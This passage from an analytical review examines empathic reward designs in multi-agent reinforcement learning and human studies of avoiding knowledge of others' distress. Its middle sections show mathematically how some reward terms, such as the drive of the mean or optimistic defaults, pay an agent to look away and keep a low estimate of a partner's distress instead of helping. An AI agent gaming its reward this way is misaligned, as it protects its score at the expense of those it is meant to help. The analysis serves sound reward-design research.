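| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

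The benevolent agents with true rewards split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Benevolence as defined here counts only the others' average reward, so a benevolent agent doesn't care how that reward is divided among them. The inequity-averse agents with estimates and look-ahead each took about a fifth of the apples.

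The comparison between 70 and 270 changes the preference and adds the look-ahead as well as replacing the true rewards, so it does not show that estimates make agents fairer. In the benevolent pair, where only the source of the rewards changes, the poorest agent gets nothing with either true or estimated rewards.

The results for the inequity-averse learners need similar care. Under true rewards, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, so agents stop eating if the penalty for being ahead is strong. Tuning therefore settled on a weak penalty. The look-ahead removes most of this false gap, and it roughly doubled the estimate-based learner's total. Without it, that learner would have made about 680, less than the 964 made with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues say they have not tested their explanation directly. The obvious test would be to give the true-reward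 learner the look-ahead in the same full-view game.

In Commons Harvest, the benevolent true-reward learner's advantage went almost entirely to one agent, which took about 560 of the 657 points. Nash welfare was 6, compared with 30 for selfish agents. But a control that ignored the others and only rescaled its own reward had the highest Nash welfare in that game, 42, so a high value there is not evidence of concern for others.

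Escape Room allows a more direct check on the estimates. The same three agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode, so Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns and reduced the weight on the gains of any agent that had been ahead. The penalty then rotated among agents, but the total return fell by about a quarter. Replacing the private records with one shared record of true returns barely changed that total, from 13.52 to 13.49 with five agents. The agents' problem was coordinating who should pull in each episode. They decided independently, and exactly the right number pulled at the first step in only 18% of episodes. This check used three seeds.

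### An accurate estimate and a misleading forecast

In another experiment on Clean Up and Commons Harvest, each agent saw only a 15 × 15 window around itself. In Clean Up, benevolent agents whose updates used estimates of others' rewards collected about 1,280 apples, as they had with a full view. Those whose updates used true rewards collected about 1,900, and the poorest agent again got nothing.

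The inequity-averse learner, which had shared evenly when given true rewards, earned nothing when given estimates. Its estimates still had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. The collapse came from the look-ahead, which applies the agent's critic to the other agent's window. That window may show a part of the map that the agent has never learned to value from the other agent's position. The critic's predictions of future reward are then wrong, and an agent averse to being ahead reacts to a lead it doesn't have.

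Two controls support this diagnosis. Removing the look-ahead while keeping the same weights brought the estimate-based learner back up to 111 apples. The true-reward learner collected 573 apples without the look-ahead and none with it. The first recovery was only partial, and the 573 comes from a separately tuned setting, so the look-ahead may not have been the whole problem. Still, the controls show that a social term can fail even when its estimate of the others' rewards is nearly perfect, if the agent combines that estimate with a poor forecast.

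### When others value different things

All of these methods assume that others value what the agent values. People make a similar assumption, known as the false consensus effect. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises the classic experiments on this effect, which Ross, Greene and House published in 1977. They asked 504 Stanford undergraduates to make choices, such as whether to wear a sandwich board, and to estimate how many of their peers would choose the same. Students who made a particular choice tended to think it was more common than did students who chose differently.

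An early artificial agent shows how the assumption can help and where it breaks down. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had a robot imagine swapping places with another agent and value the swapped situation by its own standards. A selfishness weight β then set the mix:

value = β·(own value) + (1 − β)·(own value after swapping places).

In one test, the robot shared a room with a wandering cat, and either could harm the other in a collision. A selfish robot often harmed the cat, which also removed the only danger to itself. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. The method works here because being run over is bad for both robots and cats. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may also value being plugged into a wall socket, which a cat would not. They suggest letting the other agent signal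 when the robot's empathy has failed.

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) loosened the assumption. Its agent first translates the other's situation into an analogous one of its own, then values that. If the other agent collects pellets of a different colour, the translation can recolour them as the agent's own. A network learns to change the scene as little as possible while ensuring that the learning agent would choose the move the other agent actually made. In one game, where the agent could free a locked-in companion by stepping on a button, it did so in up to 99% of episodes, compared with 44% for a selfish agent. The approach still needs some parallel between the two agents' goals, and Senadeera and colleagues expect it to struggle when the other agent's goals are richer than the learner's or unlike them.

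Mohamed and colleagues tested the assumption that agents share the same reward model by making an apple worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents in Clean Up. An agent that judges by its own reward model then gets the others' rewards wrong by a factor of two. The poorest agent was still better off with estimate-based learners than with true-reward learners, at 101 versus 1 under benevolence and 224 versus 117 under inequity aversion.

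This result is only weak evidence that estimates can replace true rewards without loss, because the test was unlikely to show a loss. No group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more, even when it could see the true values, so there was no such behaviour for estimates to disrupt. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a harder test, using a preference that does respond to the difference when it is visible, such as inequity aversion with a strong penalty for being ahead.

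An agent could read its partner's display perfectly and still be wrong about how much the partner minds, and watching more would not correct this kind of error.

### No agent could choose what its estimator saw

During training, every agent received the complete transitions of all the others, even under the partial view. Agent j's record showed j's own surroundings wherever agent i was, and no action in any of the three games could stop agent i from receiving it. The agents could not distort the estimator through learning either, because Mohamed and colleagues trained the reward model only to predict the agent's own rewards and let no learning signal from the social term reach it.

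The study therefore measures how much is lost by estimating rewards, not the incentive to avoid information. From the start, its agents had an estimator whose inputs they could not control, which is itself a possible remedy for looking away. Agents in the earlier designs could not control their inputs either. Bussmann and colleagues' robot constructed the cat's view even when the cat was out of sight, which they concede requires omniscience, and Senadeera and colleagues assume access to the other agent's transitions.

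How much is lost also depends on whether the estimate only guides an agent's actions or enters its reward. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) had agents guess each other's hidden goals by inferring which goal would have led them to act the same way. In its coin game, two agents shared a reward for collecting coins of either agent's secret colour and a penalty for coins of a third colour. The guess guided only the agent's actions, while the game computed the reward from the true colours. An agent that guessed wrong earned less, so it could gain nothing by staying ignorant. When the reward is computed from the estimate, an agent can gain by staying ignorant.

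Mohamed and colleagues argue that their agents use only information they could have obtained by watching, but an agent that has to watch to get that information can also stop doing so.

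## When does a reward based on an estimate pay an agent to look away?

An agent gets more reward by looking away when doing so keeps the estimate of the partner's distress low enough, for long enough, to outweigh what the agent could gain by looking and helping. That depends mainly on the value the reward module uses for the partner's distress while the partner is out of view. Neither Yoshida and Man's agents nor those of Mohamed and colleagues could choose to stop watching, so the answer has to come from the arithmetic of the reward.

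### What all the rewards add up to

Let D be the agent's own drive plus w times its partner's estimated drive. With the scale β put back in, the formula for total reward is

total reward = β[D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + γ²D_3 + …)].

The factor 1 − γ appears because every drive after D_0 counts twice, first in full as a loss at the end of one step and then, discounted by γ, as a gain at the start of the next. Keramati and Gutkin prove the formula for paths that end at the set point, but it also holds for paths that never end, as long as the drive stays bounded.

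If D falls by an amount d and stays there, the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ) and cancels the factor 1 − γ, so the agent gains the full βd, however D fell. Suppose the partner is at −0.5, with w at 0.5 and β at 100, as in the earlier eating example. One meal lifts the partner to −0.403 and gives the agent about 4.4 through the partner's relief. If turning away moves the estimate from −0.5 to 0, the agent gains 12.5, about as much as five meals would bring in total. Turning away also requires no further action, whereas the agent would have to keep feeding the partner because it goes on using energy.

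When the agent looks back, it loses the reward it gained by looking away. Suppose its perceived drive falls by d when it turns away, and k steps later it looks again and finds the partner unchanged. It gains βd at first and later loses βd, but the loss is discounted by γ^k, so the net gain is βd(1 − γ^k). With γ at 0.99, that is 1% of βd for one step, about 10% for ten steps and 63% for a hundred. The agent therefore gains almost nothing by looking away briefly, and has to stay ignorant for a long time to keep most of βd.

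Keramati and Gutkin predict a similar ordering in animals. If an animal is going to experience both an outcome that lowers its drive and one that raises it, it should take the drive-lowering outcome first, because discounting reduces the weight of the later one. An agent that turns away now and faces its partner later follows the same order.

### Three ways to score a partner out of view

Let h be the partner's state, with the set point at 0 and drive D(h) = h². The reward module has to turn its observations into a score, a single number for the partner's drive. It can do this in at least three ways, which all give the same score when the observations determine h exactly.

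A *memoryless* score uses only the current display. When there is no display, the module falls back on a default, and the set point is a tempting choice because it is zero. With that default, an agent can see its partner at −1, turn away and get full relief, because the score drops from 1 to 0. Having seen the distress first doesn't help the partner. Yoshida and Man's decoder also uses only the current display, but the display never disappeared, so they did not have to choose a default.

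The *drive of the mean* requires a module that remembers. It keeps a probability for each state the partner might be in, averages the states and squares the result. If the module has seen the partner at −1, the average stays at −1 after the agent turns away, so known distress stays felt. The incentive to look away arises earlier, before the agent has found out. Write o for what the agent would observe if it looked, and E[h|o] for the module's average estimate afterwards. Averaged over everything the agent might see, the score after looking is

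E[(E[h|o])²] = (E[h])² + Var(E[h|o]).

The first term on the right is the score without looking. Looking therefore lowers the agent's score by w·Var(E[h|o]) on average, before the agent acts on what it sees. The variance measures how far the observation is likely to move the estimate. If the partner is equally likely to be at 0 or −1, a perfectly clear look has a variance of 0.25 and lowers the average score by 0.125 at w = 0.5. A blurred display that is right 80% of the time moves the estimate only to −0.2 or −0.8, and lowers the average score by 0.045. So this agent prefers a blurred view to a clear one if it isn't going to help.

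A designer could easily build this score by accident. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average, and squaring its output gives the drive of the mean. Yoshida and Man's agent computes its partner's drive in this order, but its constant view of the display leaves little uncertainty to ignore. The same bias can affect the inequity-averse agents of Mohamed and colleagues. If an agent estimates that another is equally likely to be 10 points ahead or 10 behind, the average gap is zero, so a penalty based on that average is also zero, although either gap would bring a penalty.

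The gap depends on the shape of the drive. With a linear drive like Sanyal's, a partner equally likely to be at 0 or −1 has an average drive of 0.5 whether or not the agent looks. In Keramati and Gutkin's general formula, the drive for a single variable is the deviation raised to the power n/m. They choose n larger than m, partly because this makes an agent avoid risk, since frequent small deviations then do less harm than rare drastic ones. The same curvature makes the drive calculated from the partner's mean state too low whenever that state is uncertain. An agent that uses the mean therefore ignores risks to its partner that it would avoid for itself.

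The *expected drive* squares first and averages afterwards. It equals

E[h²|o] = (E[h|o])² + Var(h|o),

so it adds back the uncertainty that the drive of the mean leaves out. It is also linear in the probabilities: a 50% chance of severe hunger always scores half as much as certain severe hunger. Good news lowers the score and bad news raises it, and before the agent looks these changes balance out on average. Looking then has no price of its own, and any advantage comes from what the agent does afterwards.

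### A partner who may need help

Suppose the partner is equally likely to be at 0 or −1. The coupling weight w is 0.5, and helping restores the partner to 0 but carries a penalty of 0.4 for the agent. Assume that β is 1, that the outcome lasts, and that the short delay between looking and helping can be ignored. Each option's average penalty is then w times the final score, plus the penalty for any help.

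| What the agent does | True state or expected drive | Drive of the mean | Memoryless, default 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks away and does nothing | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Looks, and helps if needed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Looks, and never helps | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Helps without looking | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The agent looks and helps when its reward is based on the true state or the expected drive. When the reward is based on the drive of the mean, the agent looks away, because it loses 0.125 by not looking and 0.20 by looking and then helping. Looking adds 0.125 to the loss, and helping instead of putting up with the distress reduces it by only 0.05.

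All the scores are the same after a clear look. An agent with the drive of the mean that happened to see its partner at −1 would help, since 0.4 is less than 0.5. An observer who tested it only with partners in plain view would therefore see it help reliably.

The two agents differ in whether they help when the cost of helping, c, is between 0.25 and 0.5. An agent that looks has to help only half the time, so looking and helping has an average cost of c/2. This is less than the expected drive of 0.25 when c is below 0.5, but less than the drive of the mean, 0.125, only when c is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the agent with the expected drive therefore looks and helps, while the agent with the drive of the mean looks away. Above 0.5, neither would help. The agent with the drive of the mean still avoids looking and the other has no preference, but the partner fares equally badly with both.

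The range widens as distress becomes rarer. If the partner is at −1 with probability p, looking and helping lowers the agent's expected reward by pc. Looking away lowers it by wp under the expected drive, but only by wp² under the drive of the mean, so an agent scored on the drive of the mean looks only if c is below wp. At p = 0.1 and w = 0.5, it looks away if helping would lower its reward by more than 0.05, while the true-state agent would still accept a loss of up to 0.5. Emergencies are usually rare and demanding, so the drive of the mean is a bad score for an agent that is supposed to notice them.

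With the memoryless score and a default of 0, looking away has no penalty, so the agent never chooses to help if helping carries any penalty.

### Why free information is safe with the expected drive

The expected drive meets the conditions of a well-known theorem in decision theory, under which a rational agent never expects to do worse by taking in free information before it acts. The theorem is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, draws attention to a neglected forerunner, an article Hosiasson published in 1931. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had also sketched a version in notes he never published.

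The proof is short. As Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets it out, the values of deciding with and without information differ only in the order of two operations. Let g(k, j) be the value of act j when the observation turns out to be k, weighted by the probability of k. An uninformed agent has to choose one act for every case, so it gets the largest of the sums. An informed agent can choose separately in each case, so it gets the sum of the largest values:

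Σ_k max_j g(k, j) ≥ max_j Σ_k g(k, j).

The left side can't be smaller, because the informed agent could ignore what it learned and take the same act every time. In the example, the uninformed agent's best choice is to do nothing, which gives an expected loss of 0.25. The informed agent does nothing when the partner is well and helps when it isn't, which gives an expected loss of 0.20, so looking reduces the expected loss by 0.05.

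*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives the exact conditions. The information must be free and true, and exactly one of the possible observations must hold in any given case. The agent must also update its probabilities by conditioning on what it has learned. Looking is then strictly better if there is some chance that it will make the agent's original choice no longer the best one. Pettigrew also credits Hosiasson with a related result, that the more informative of two such sources of information is never worth less. Economists usually cite David Blackwell's 1951 paper *Comparison of Experiments*, which extends this work much further.

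The guarantee holds only on average. Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks it is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8 to her whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy. She plans to stay in, then learns that it isn't raining and goes out. If it is windy, she ends up with 6 instead of 8, even though what she learned was true.

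Skyrms also assumes that looking does not change the thing the agent looks at. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he checks that it is dry by lighting it. An agent that had to wake its sleeping partner to check on it would have a similar problem. The agent must also be sure that it will update properly and then choose the best act. The theorem fails for evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good the news of having chosen it would be. Skyrms describes such an agent refusing a free peek into a box because it foresees that after peeking it will make a choice that tends to go with an empty box.

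The drive of the mean rewards ignorance for a reason that none of these exceptions covers. The theorem assumes that the value of an outcome depends only on the act and the state of the world, but with the drive of the mean it also depends on how much the agent knows. An agent that leaves its partner at −1 receives a penalty of 0.5 if it has looked and 0.125 if it hasn't, although nothing else about the world differs. Looking can therefore add a penalty of its own, which the theorem assumes it does not.

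### When the planner knows more than the reward module

Even with a sound score, the agent can have an incentive to look away if its reward module has less information than its planner. Suppose the module computes the expected drive correctly from its camera and, with no view of the partner, assumes an equal chance of 0 and −1. The planner has a microphone that doesn't feed into the module, and it hears the partner crying, so it knows that the partner is at −1. If the agent looks, the module will detect this too, and the agent will lose 0.4 by helping or 0.5 by not helping. Knowing that its partner is in distress therefore leads the agent to look away, which keeps the penalty at 0.25.

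The expected drive makes looking neutral only when judged by the module's own probabilities. Suppose the module estimates the chance of distress at q and the planner estimates it at p. Let w be the penalty for a partner's distress and c the reward lost by helping, with c below w. Not looking lowers expected reward by wq, while looking, and helping if needed, lowers it by pc. If q is 0.5, w is 0.5 and c is 0.4, the agent looks when p is below 0.625 and turns away when p is higher, so it avoids the partners most likely to need help. With a true-state term, it would look, and help if needed, whenever p is above zero.

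An agent can acquire this habit without knowing anything about its reward module. A trial-and-error learner responds to the average reward that follows its actions, so the true frequency of distress replaces the planner's p. If partners are in distress 70% of the time and the module's assumed rate is 50%, looking and helping reduces reward by 0.28 on average, while looking away reduces it by 0.25. Training will then favour movements that keep the camera pointed away from partners.

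The module's forecasts also matter, because a partner's state can change while nobody watches. Suppose the module has seen the partner at −1 and assumes that, after a while, there is a 50% chance that somebody else has fed it. The expected drive falls to 0.5, and its cost to 0.25. If the forecast is right, the agent gains nothing by turning away, since looking without helping would also give a cost of 0.25 on average. If nobody else is there to feed the partner and the planner knows it, the agent gains the whole reduction by looking away. With the drive of the mean, the cost falls to 0.125 even when the forecast is right, so the agent feels known distress in full only while the module remains sure of it.

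For all these scores, the agent's profit from looking away is

(average cost if it looks and then does its best) − (cost if it doesn't look) − (cost of looking away itself),

where the average uses the planner's probabilities, or the true frequencies for an agent that learns by trial and error. Looking away pays when this is positive. For that, the agent needs some action that affects what reaches the reward module. If the truth reaches the module anyway after k steps, through a loud cry for example, the agent has only postponed the cost and keeps roughly the fraction 1 − γ^k of its profit.

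An agent often loses little by looking away. Turning a camera takes one step, and not asking a question takes none. But the agent can lose a lot if it needs the same view for its own purposes, such as finding food that lies next to its partner.

### A pessimistic default and constant checking

The incentive reverses when the module defaults to the worst case. Suppose the memoryless score defaults to −1 when the partner is out of view. Not looking now reduces the agent's reward by 0.5, while looking and helping if needed reduces it by 0.20. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.30 in reward for a view of its partner that is really worth 0.05. If the partner is certain to be well, the view is worth 0.5 to the agent and nothing to the partner.

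The agent has a reason to keep watching its partner, because the score keeps no record of earlier checks and returns to −1 as soon as the agent turns away. In a world like Yoshida and Man's row of five positions, with a display visible only from close by, the agent would incur a penalty for every step away from its partner, including the steps it takes to fetch the partner's food.

Intermediate defaults can produce both faults in the same agent. A default of −0.71 gives a score of about 0.5, which matches the expected drive before the agent has looked, so the first look adds no penalty on average. If the agent then finds its partner at −1, it can turn away and reduce its penalty from 0.5 to 0.25, which is less than the 0.4 penalty for helping. If it finds its partner well, it keeps watching to hold the penalty at zero. Helping beats turning away only when the default is worse than about −0.89,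 and an agent with such a default incurs a large penalty whenever it can't see its partner.

### Feelings about beliefs, and prediction errors

Economists have studied a similar problem in people. A person may suffer from what she believes, but in standard theory, information matters only because it improves choices. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy's 2001 theory of anticipatory feelings lets well-being also depend on states such as anxiety about an uncertain future.

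When an agent is penalized for its beliefs, the shape of the penalty determines whether it wants to know its partner's state. Let p again be the probability that the partner is at −1. If the penalty is the expected drive, it equals wp, which is linear in p, so an agent that can't act on the news doesn't care whether it finds out. If the penalty is the drive of the mean, it equals wp², which curves upward. At p = 0.5 this penalty is 0.125, half the average of the penalties at p = 0 and p = 1, so the agent prefers not to know. If the penalty curved downward instead, uncertainty would be worse on average than knowing, and the agent would give up some reward to find out.

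The comparison with people has a limit. A person's anxiety is part of how well her life goes, so it may be sensible for her to avoid bad news she can do nothing about. The agent's estimate only stands in for the partner's condition, so the design fails at its purpose when the agent protects the estimate in ways that harm the partner.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, traces information avoidance to optimism. His paper asks how an agent could choose its own goals, and proposes that it should seek outcomes that turn out better than it expected. At each step the agent compares its estimate V̂ of future reward with what happens next, which gives a prediction error:

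δ_t = r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t).

The discounted sum of these errors simplifies in the same way as the sum of drive reductions, except that the two copies of each later estimate now cancel completely. On average, the sum is V − V̂, the reward the agent will actually get minus the reward it expected at the start.

Gershman therefore predicts that an agent that expects too much will avoid information, because it would bring disappointment, and that one that expects too little will seek information, because it would bring pleasant surprises. He uses this idea to explain an experiment in which pigeons chose between an option that always brought food and one that brought it half the time, with a coloured light that revealed the result in advance. The birds preferred the uncertain option even though it gave them half as much food, but only when the lights were informative. Gershman suggests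 that the delay between light and food makes the birds underestimate what is coming, which would fit the finding that they prefer the uncertain option mainly when the delay is long.

The defaults of an empathic agent fit this pattern, since the optimistic one rewards ignorance and the pessimistic one rewards checking. The drive of the mean doesn't fit it, because the agent gains by staying ignorant even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate. This happens because the module squares the average instead of averaging the squares.

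Gershman argues that his measure is hard to game through self-deception, because an agent that came to expect great rewards everywhere would have no pleasant surprises left. A reward for low estimated drive lacks this safeguard, since an agent that comes to believe its partner is well in every situation receives the full reward.

Gershman's prediction about avoidance, however, does not follow from the formula alone. He holds V̂ fixed when he adds up the errors, and notes that maximising the sum is then the same as maximising real reward. The estimates along the way cancel, so postponing bad news does not change the sum from a given starting point. Avoidance has to arise some other way, for example when the agent chooses between situations it is more or less optimistic about.

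The two sums differ because of a single factor of γ. The prediction error multiplies the next estimate by γ, while the drive-reduction reward subtracts the next drive in full, which leaves the fraction 1 − γ of every later drive in the total. A designer could remove this remainder by using the reward β(D_t − γD_{t+1}) instead. The total would then be βD_0 whatever the agent did, so the agent would have no reason to look away and keep a false estimate, but also no reason to keep a partner fed, because both incentives come from the remainder.

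## Do people avoid learning about others' distress?

People often avoid learning about others' distress when it is easy to do so. The reason is less clear, because laziness, the burden of helping and the wish to think well of oneself can all lead to the same behaviour as a reward based on perceived distress. Experiments vary a lot in how well they separate these causes.

### A reward for friends who seem well

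Steven Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) proposes that people have an innate "Sympathy Reward" that makes them feel good when their friends and idols seem happy and bad when they seem to suffer. The reward depends on the observer's impression of how the other person is doing, so in an artificial agent it would be an estimate-based term.

The estimate also depends on beliefs about people who are out of view. According to Byrnes, a person who merely believes that a distant friend is suffering also feels bad. Leaving the room therefore gives her little relief. She also has to stop thinking about her friend or come to believe that he is all right.

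Byrnes lists five ways Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to real suffering. The observer may not be thinking about the sufferer. She may think about him without any gut sense that he is a person, for example because she is looking at his deformities instead of his face. She may see him as an enemy, in which case his suffering feels good. She may see him as unimportant, which weakens her sympathy but doesn't eliminate it. Or she may think he is doing well when he isn't.

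Byrnes argues that Sympathy Reward motivates people to avoid sympathizing with someone who is suffering, because doing so is unpleasant. The simplest way is to look elsewhere and think about something else, but people can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine or is a bad person. Sympathy Reward therefore gives people a reason to relieve suffering and a reason to ignore it, and ignoring it is usually easier. Byrnes is puzzled that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend, and suggests that anxiety, affection and the wish for approval all help keep people's attention on the friend.

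In Byrnes's theory, the reward comes from a hypothetical circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and he argues mostly from everyday experience. His five failures cover nearly every form of indifference, so an example of indifference is weak evidence for his explanation. A better test is whether people look away more when looking would hurt them more.

### Keeping a distance

Zaki (2014) reviewed the evidence in *Empathy* and argued that people regulate their empathy according to what they want. They may avoid empathy because sharing someone's suffering hurts, because it could lead them to make sacrifices to help, or because they are competing with that person. They may seek it because happiness is pleasant to share, because empathy brings them closer to others, or because it makes a good impression. People do much of this regulating before they feel anything. For example, someone who notices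 a homeless person in a wheelchair 100 feet ahead can cross the street before seeing his face.

In one of the experiments Zaki describes, Pancer (1988) set up an unattended table in a busy university walkway, with a charity appeal that pictured either a suffering child or a healthy one. Passers-by kept further away from the table when the child pictured was suffering.

Davis and colleagues (1999) measured personal distress, the bad feeling a person gets around someone who is suffering. People prone to it were less willing to volunteer for work that would bring them close to suffering, such as helping disfigured patients or victims of sexual assault. This held for students choosing among hypothetical jobs and for members of the community who actually volunteered.

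The study by Davis and colleagues fits Byrnes's prediction well, since the people most distressed by others' suffering were the ones who stayed away. But the result is a correlation, and people who are easily distressed may also expect to be bad at such work. In Pancer's study, the passers-by may have been avoiding the request for money, since a picture of a suffering child makes a charity appeal stronger. They had also presumably glimpsed the picture already, so they were limiting their contact with distress they knew about.

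Zaki lists six studies in which people kept out of a situation to avoid sharing someone's pain. Four of them concern people with disabilities or depression. Awkwardness or prejudice could explain those four just as well as sympathy could.

People who can't leave sometimes change their view of the sufferer. In an experiment by Lerner and Simmons (1966), participants watched someone receive electric shocks. Those who expected to keep watching thought worse of the victim than those who expected to stop sooner. This looks like Byrnes's third or fourth failure. In Brock and Buss (1962), participants who were made to feel responsible for delivering shocks judged the shocks to be less painful, which is closer to the fifth. Zaki also counts studies in which doctors and nurses underestimated their patients' pain. That evidence is more ambiguous, because people who see severe pain every day may just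 be comparing each patient with worse cases.

### The price of helping

Some avoidance occurs when no one is visibly suffering. In a study that Zaki summarises, people recycled less when the recycling machines had an option to donate the proceeds to charity. In another, warning people that fundraisers would come to their door led them to avoid the visit and give less. Refusing a request is unpleasant even when the person asking is not in distress, so these people may have been avoiding the request itself.

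People may also avoid feeling sympathy when helping would demand a lot of them. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, describe an earlier experiment by Shaw, Batson and Todd in which participants could choose how emotional an appeal for help they would hear. Those who expected helping to require a large commitment chose the less emotional version. This suggests that sympathy could have moved them to help, since a person who felt none could have listened to the emotional appeal and then refused.

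Cameron and Payne used the same idea to explain the "collapse of compassion," in which people often feel less for many victims than for one. They suspected that people hold back their feelings because they expect a large group to be overwhelming or expensive to help, whereas a common explanation is that emotions don't respond to numbers.

In their first experiment, 120 students saw photographs of either one child or eight children from Darfur, with names and ages. Half expected to be asked later how much they would donate, and the others expected only to rate their feelings. Expecting the donation request lowered compassion among students who saw eight children (p = .01) but made no significant difference among those who saw one. Students who did not expect a request felt more compassion for eight children than for one (p = .05).

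This result suggests that avoiding distress was not the only cause of the numbness. Eight suffering children are just as distressing when nobody has asked for money, so students who only wanted to protect themselves from distress should have been just as numb without the request. The request meant that feeling for the children could cost the students money.

The second experiment tracked feelings from moment to moment. Sixty students, all expecting a donation request, moved a slider for one minute to show how upset they felt about one, four or eight children. They also filled in a questionnaire on how well they control their emotions. High scorers were less upset when there were more children, while low scorers showed no significant difference. The high scorers' feelings toward the larger groups stayed low from the start instead of rising and then falling, so these students seem to have prevented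 the emotion rather than suppressed it afterwards.

Cameron and Payne then told 112 students either to stay detached or to let themselves feel. Those told to stay detached became more upset over the minute about one child but not about eight. Those told to feel became more upset at a similar rate in both cases.

The evidence is suggestive but fragile. The samples were small, and several of the key p-values lie between .03 and .05. In the first experiment, the collapse itself was not significant, since students who expected a request did not feel significantly less for eight children than for one (p = .28). In the third, Cameron and Payne directly compared the two groups that responded to eight children, and the instruction to stay detached did not significantly lower feelings (p = .32). When they pooled the three experiments, they did find a significant drop under the conditions where they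 had predicted one.

None of these students could avoid the information, because the photographs stayed on the screen for the whole minute. They seem to have kept themselves from feeling the distress they saw. So people can avoid feeling others' distress even after seeing it.

### Choosing not to know what a choice does

Economists have studied more directly how people avoid information. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants choose between two options, A and B, that determined how much they and another person would earn. The chooser always earned $6 from A and $5 from B. The other person's earnings depended on which of two versions of the game the pair was in.

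| Version | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the other | $5 for each |
| Interests agree | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the other | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the other |

When choosers knew that their interests conflicted with the other person's, 74% took B and gave up a dollar so that the other person could have four more. In another condition, choosers knew only that the two versions were equally likely, and could click a button for free to find out which one applied. About half didn't click. Among choosers in this condition whose interests did conflict with the other person's, only 37% took B.

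A person who cares only about how much she and the other person end up with should click if she would choose B when she knows the payoffs. Suppose she clicks, then takes B if their interests conflict and A if they agree. She earns $5.50 on average and the other person gets $5. If she takes A without clicking, she earns $6 and the other person gets $3 on average. Clicking therefore reduces her average earnings by 50 cents and brings the other person $2 more. This is the same trade-off as giving up $1 to bring the other person $4, with both amounts halved because their interests conflict only half the time.

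So some people who would have been generous with full information preferred not to have it, or at least didn't bother to get it. A reward based on perceived welfare could explain this if a 50% chance of having cost someone $4 hurts less than half as much as knowing it for certain. A penalty with this shape also gives an artificial agent an incentive to look away. Dana and colleagues instead propose that many people are fair mainly because they dislike *appearing* unfair, to themselves or to others.

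The original design made it easier to stay ignorant, since that required doing nothing, while clicking to reveal the other person's payoffs took a little effort and delayed the payment. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these differences with paper folders. Choosers had to open either a folder marked to reveal the payoffs or one marked not to, and both took the same time and effort. The procedure was double-blind, so the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what.

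The results hardly changed. Of the choosers who could stay ignorant, 53% did, and all of them chose A. When interests conflicted, 78% chose B if they could see the payoffs, but only 22% did if they had to ask to see them (p = .028). Only 27 of the 54 students were choosers, so each percentage is based on few people. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that people stayed ignorant only to save a little effort or only to impress an observer.

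*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. When participants could easily learn how their choice would affect others, 40% avoided finding out. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when they were given it. Vu and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits the idea that people stay ignorant to have an excuse for being selfish, so they can still think well of themselves.

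### Inattention and effort

People may also stay ignorant because they aren't paying much attention. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested how often this happens, using 4,626 participants in total. Most were online workers playing for a tenth of the original amounts. The chooser's own money is at stake in the usual version of the game, but in their control version that money went to a third person, so the chooser had nothing to gain from either option and needed no excuse.

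People still often avoided the information. In the three online studies, 65% to 72% did so when their own money was at stake, and 52% to 55% when it wasn't. In a fourth study, 222 University of Pennsylvania students played for the original amounts, and the rates were 62% and 41%. Exley and Kessler attribute the difference between the two versions to concern for one's image. By that measure, image concern accounts for 19% to 34% of the avoidance, less than half of what the usual method would estimate.

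The researchers then removed the conflict. In the new game, the chooser got 50 cents whichever option she took, and the other person got either 10 or 50 cents. A chooser who found out which option paid the other person more could help without giving up any money. Some participants also had to say whether they wanted this information before they could pick an option.

| Whose money is at stake | Original payoffs | No conflict | No conflict, must first say whether to look |
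|---|---|---|---|
| The chooser's and another's | 62–72% avoid | 44–47% avoid | 25% avoid |
| Two other people's | 41–55% avoid | 43–45% avoid | 20% avoid |

Nearly half of participants avoided the information even when it could only do good. When shown the payoffs, more than 90% chose the option that helped the other person, so participants were not indifferent to that person. A small change to the screen cut avoidance by about half, which suggests that many people had been confused, lazy or inattentive.

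If the causes add up, the difference between the original rate and the no-conflict rate, 18 to 28 percentage points, is due to everything that depends on a conflict of interests, including any wish not to know about somebody's loss. The 40% average that Vu and colleagues found probably also includes many people who weren't really avoiding anything.

However, Exley and Kessler's control does not separate self-image from sympathy. Suppose a chooser suffers when she *knows* that the other person got only 10 cents. When her own money is at stake and she learns that their interests conflict, she must either give up money to help the other person or know about the other person's loss. In the control version, she can prevent that loss without giving up anything of her own. A reward based on the other person's perceived welfare would therefore produce the same kind of difference that Exley and Kessler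 attribute to self-image.

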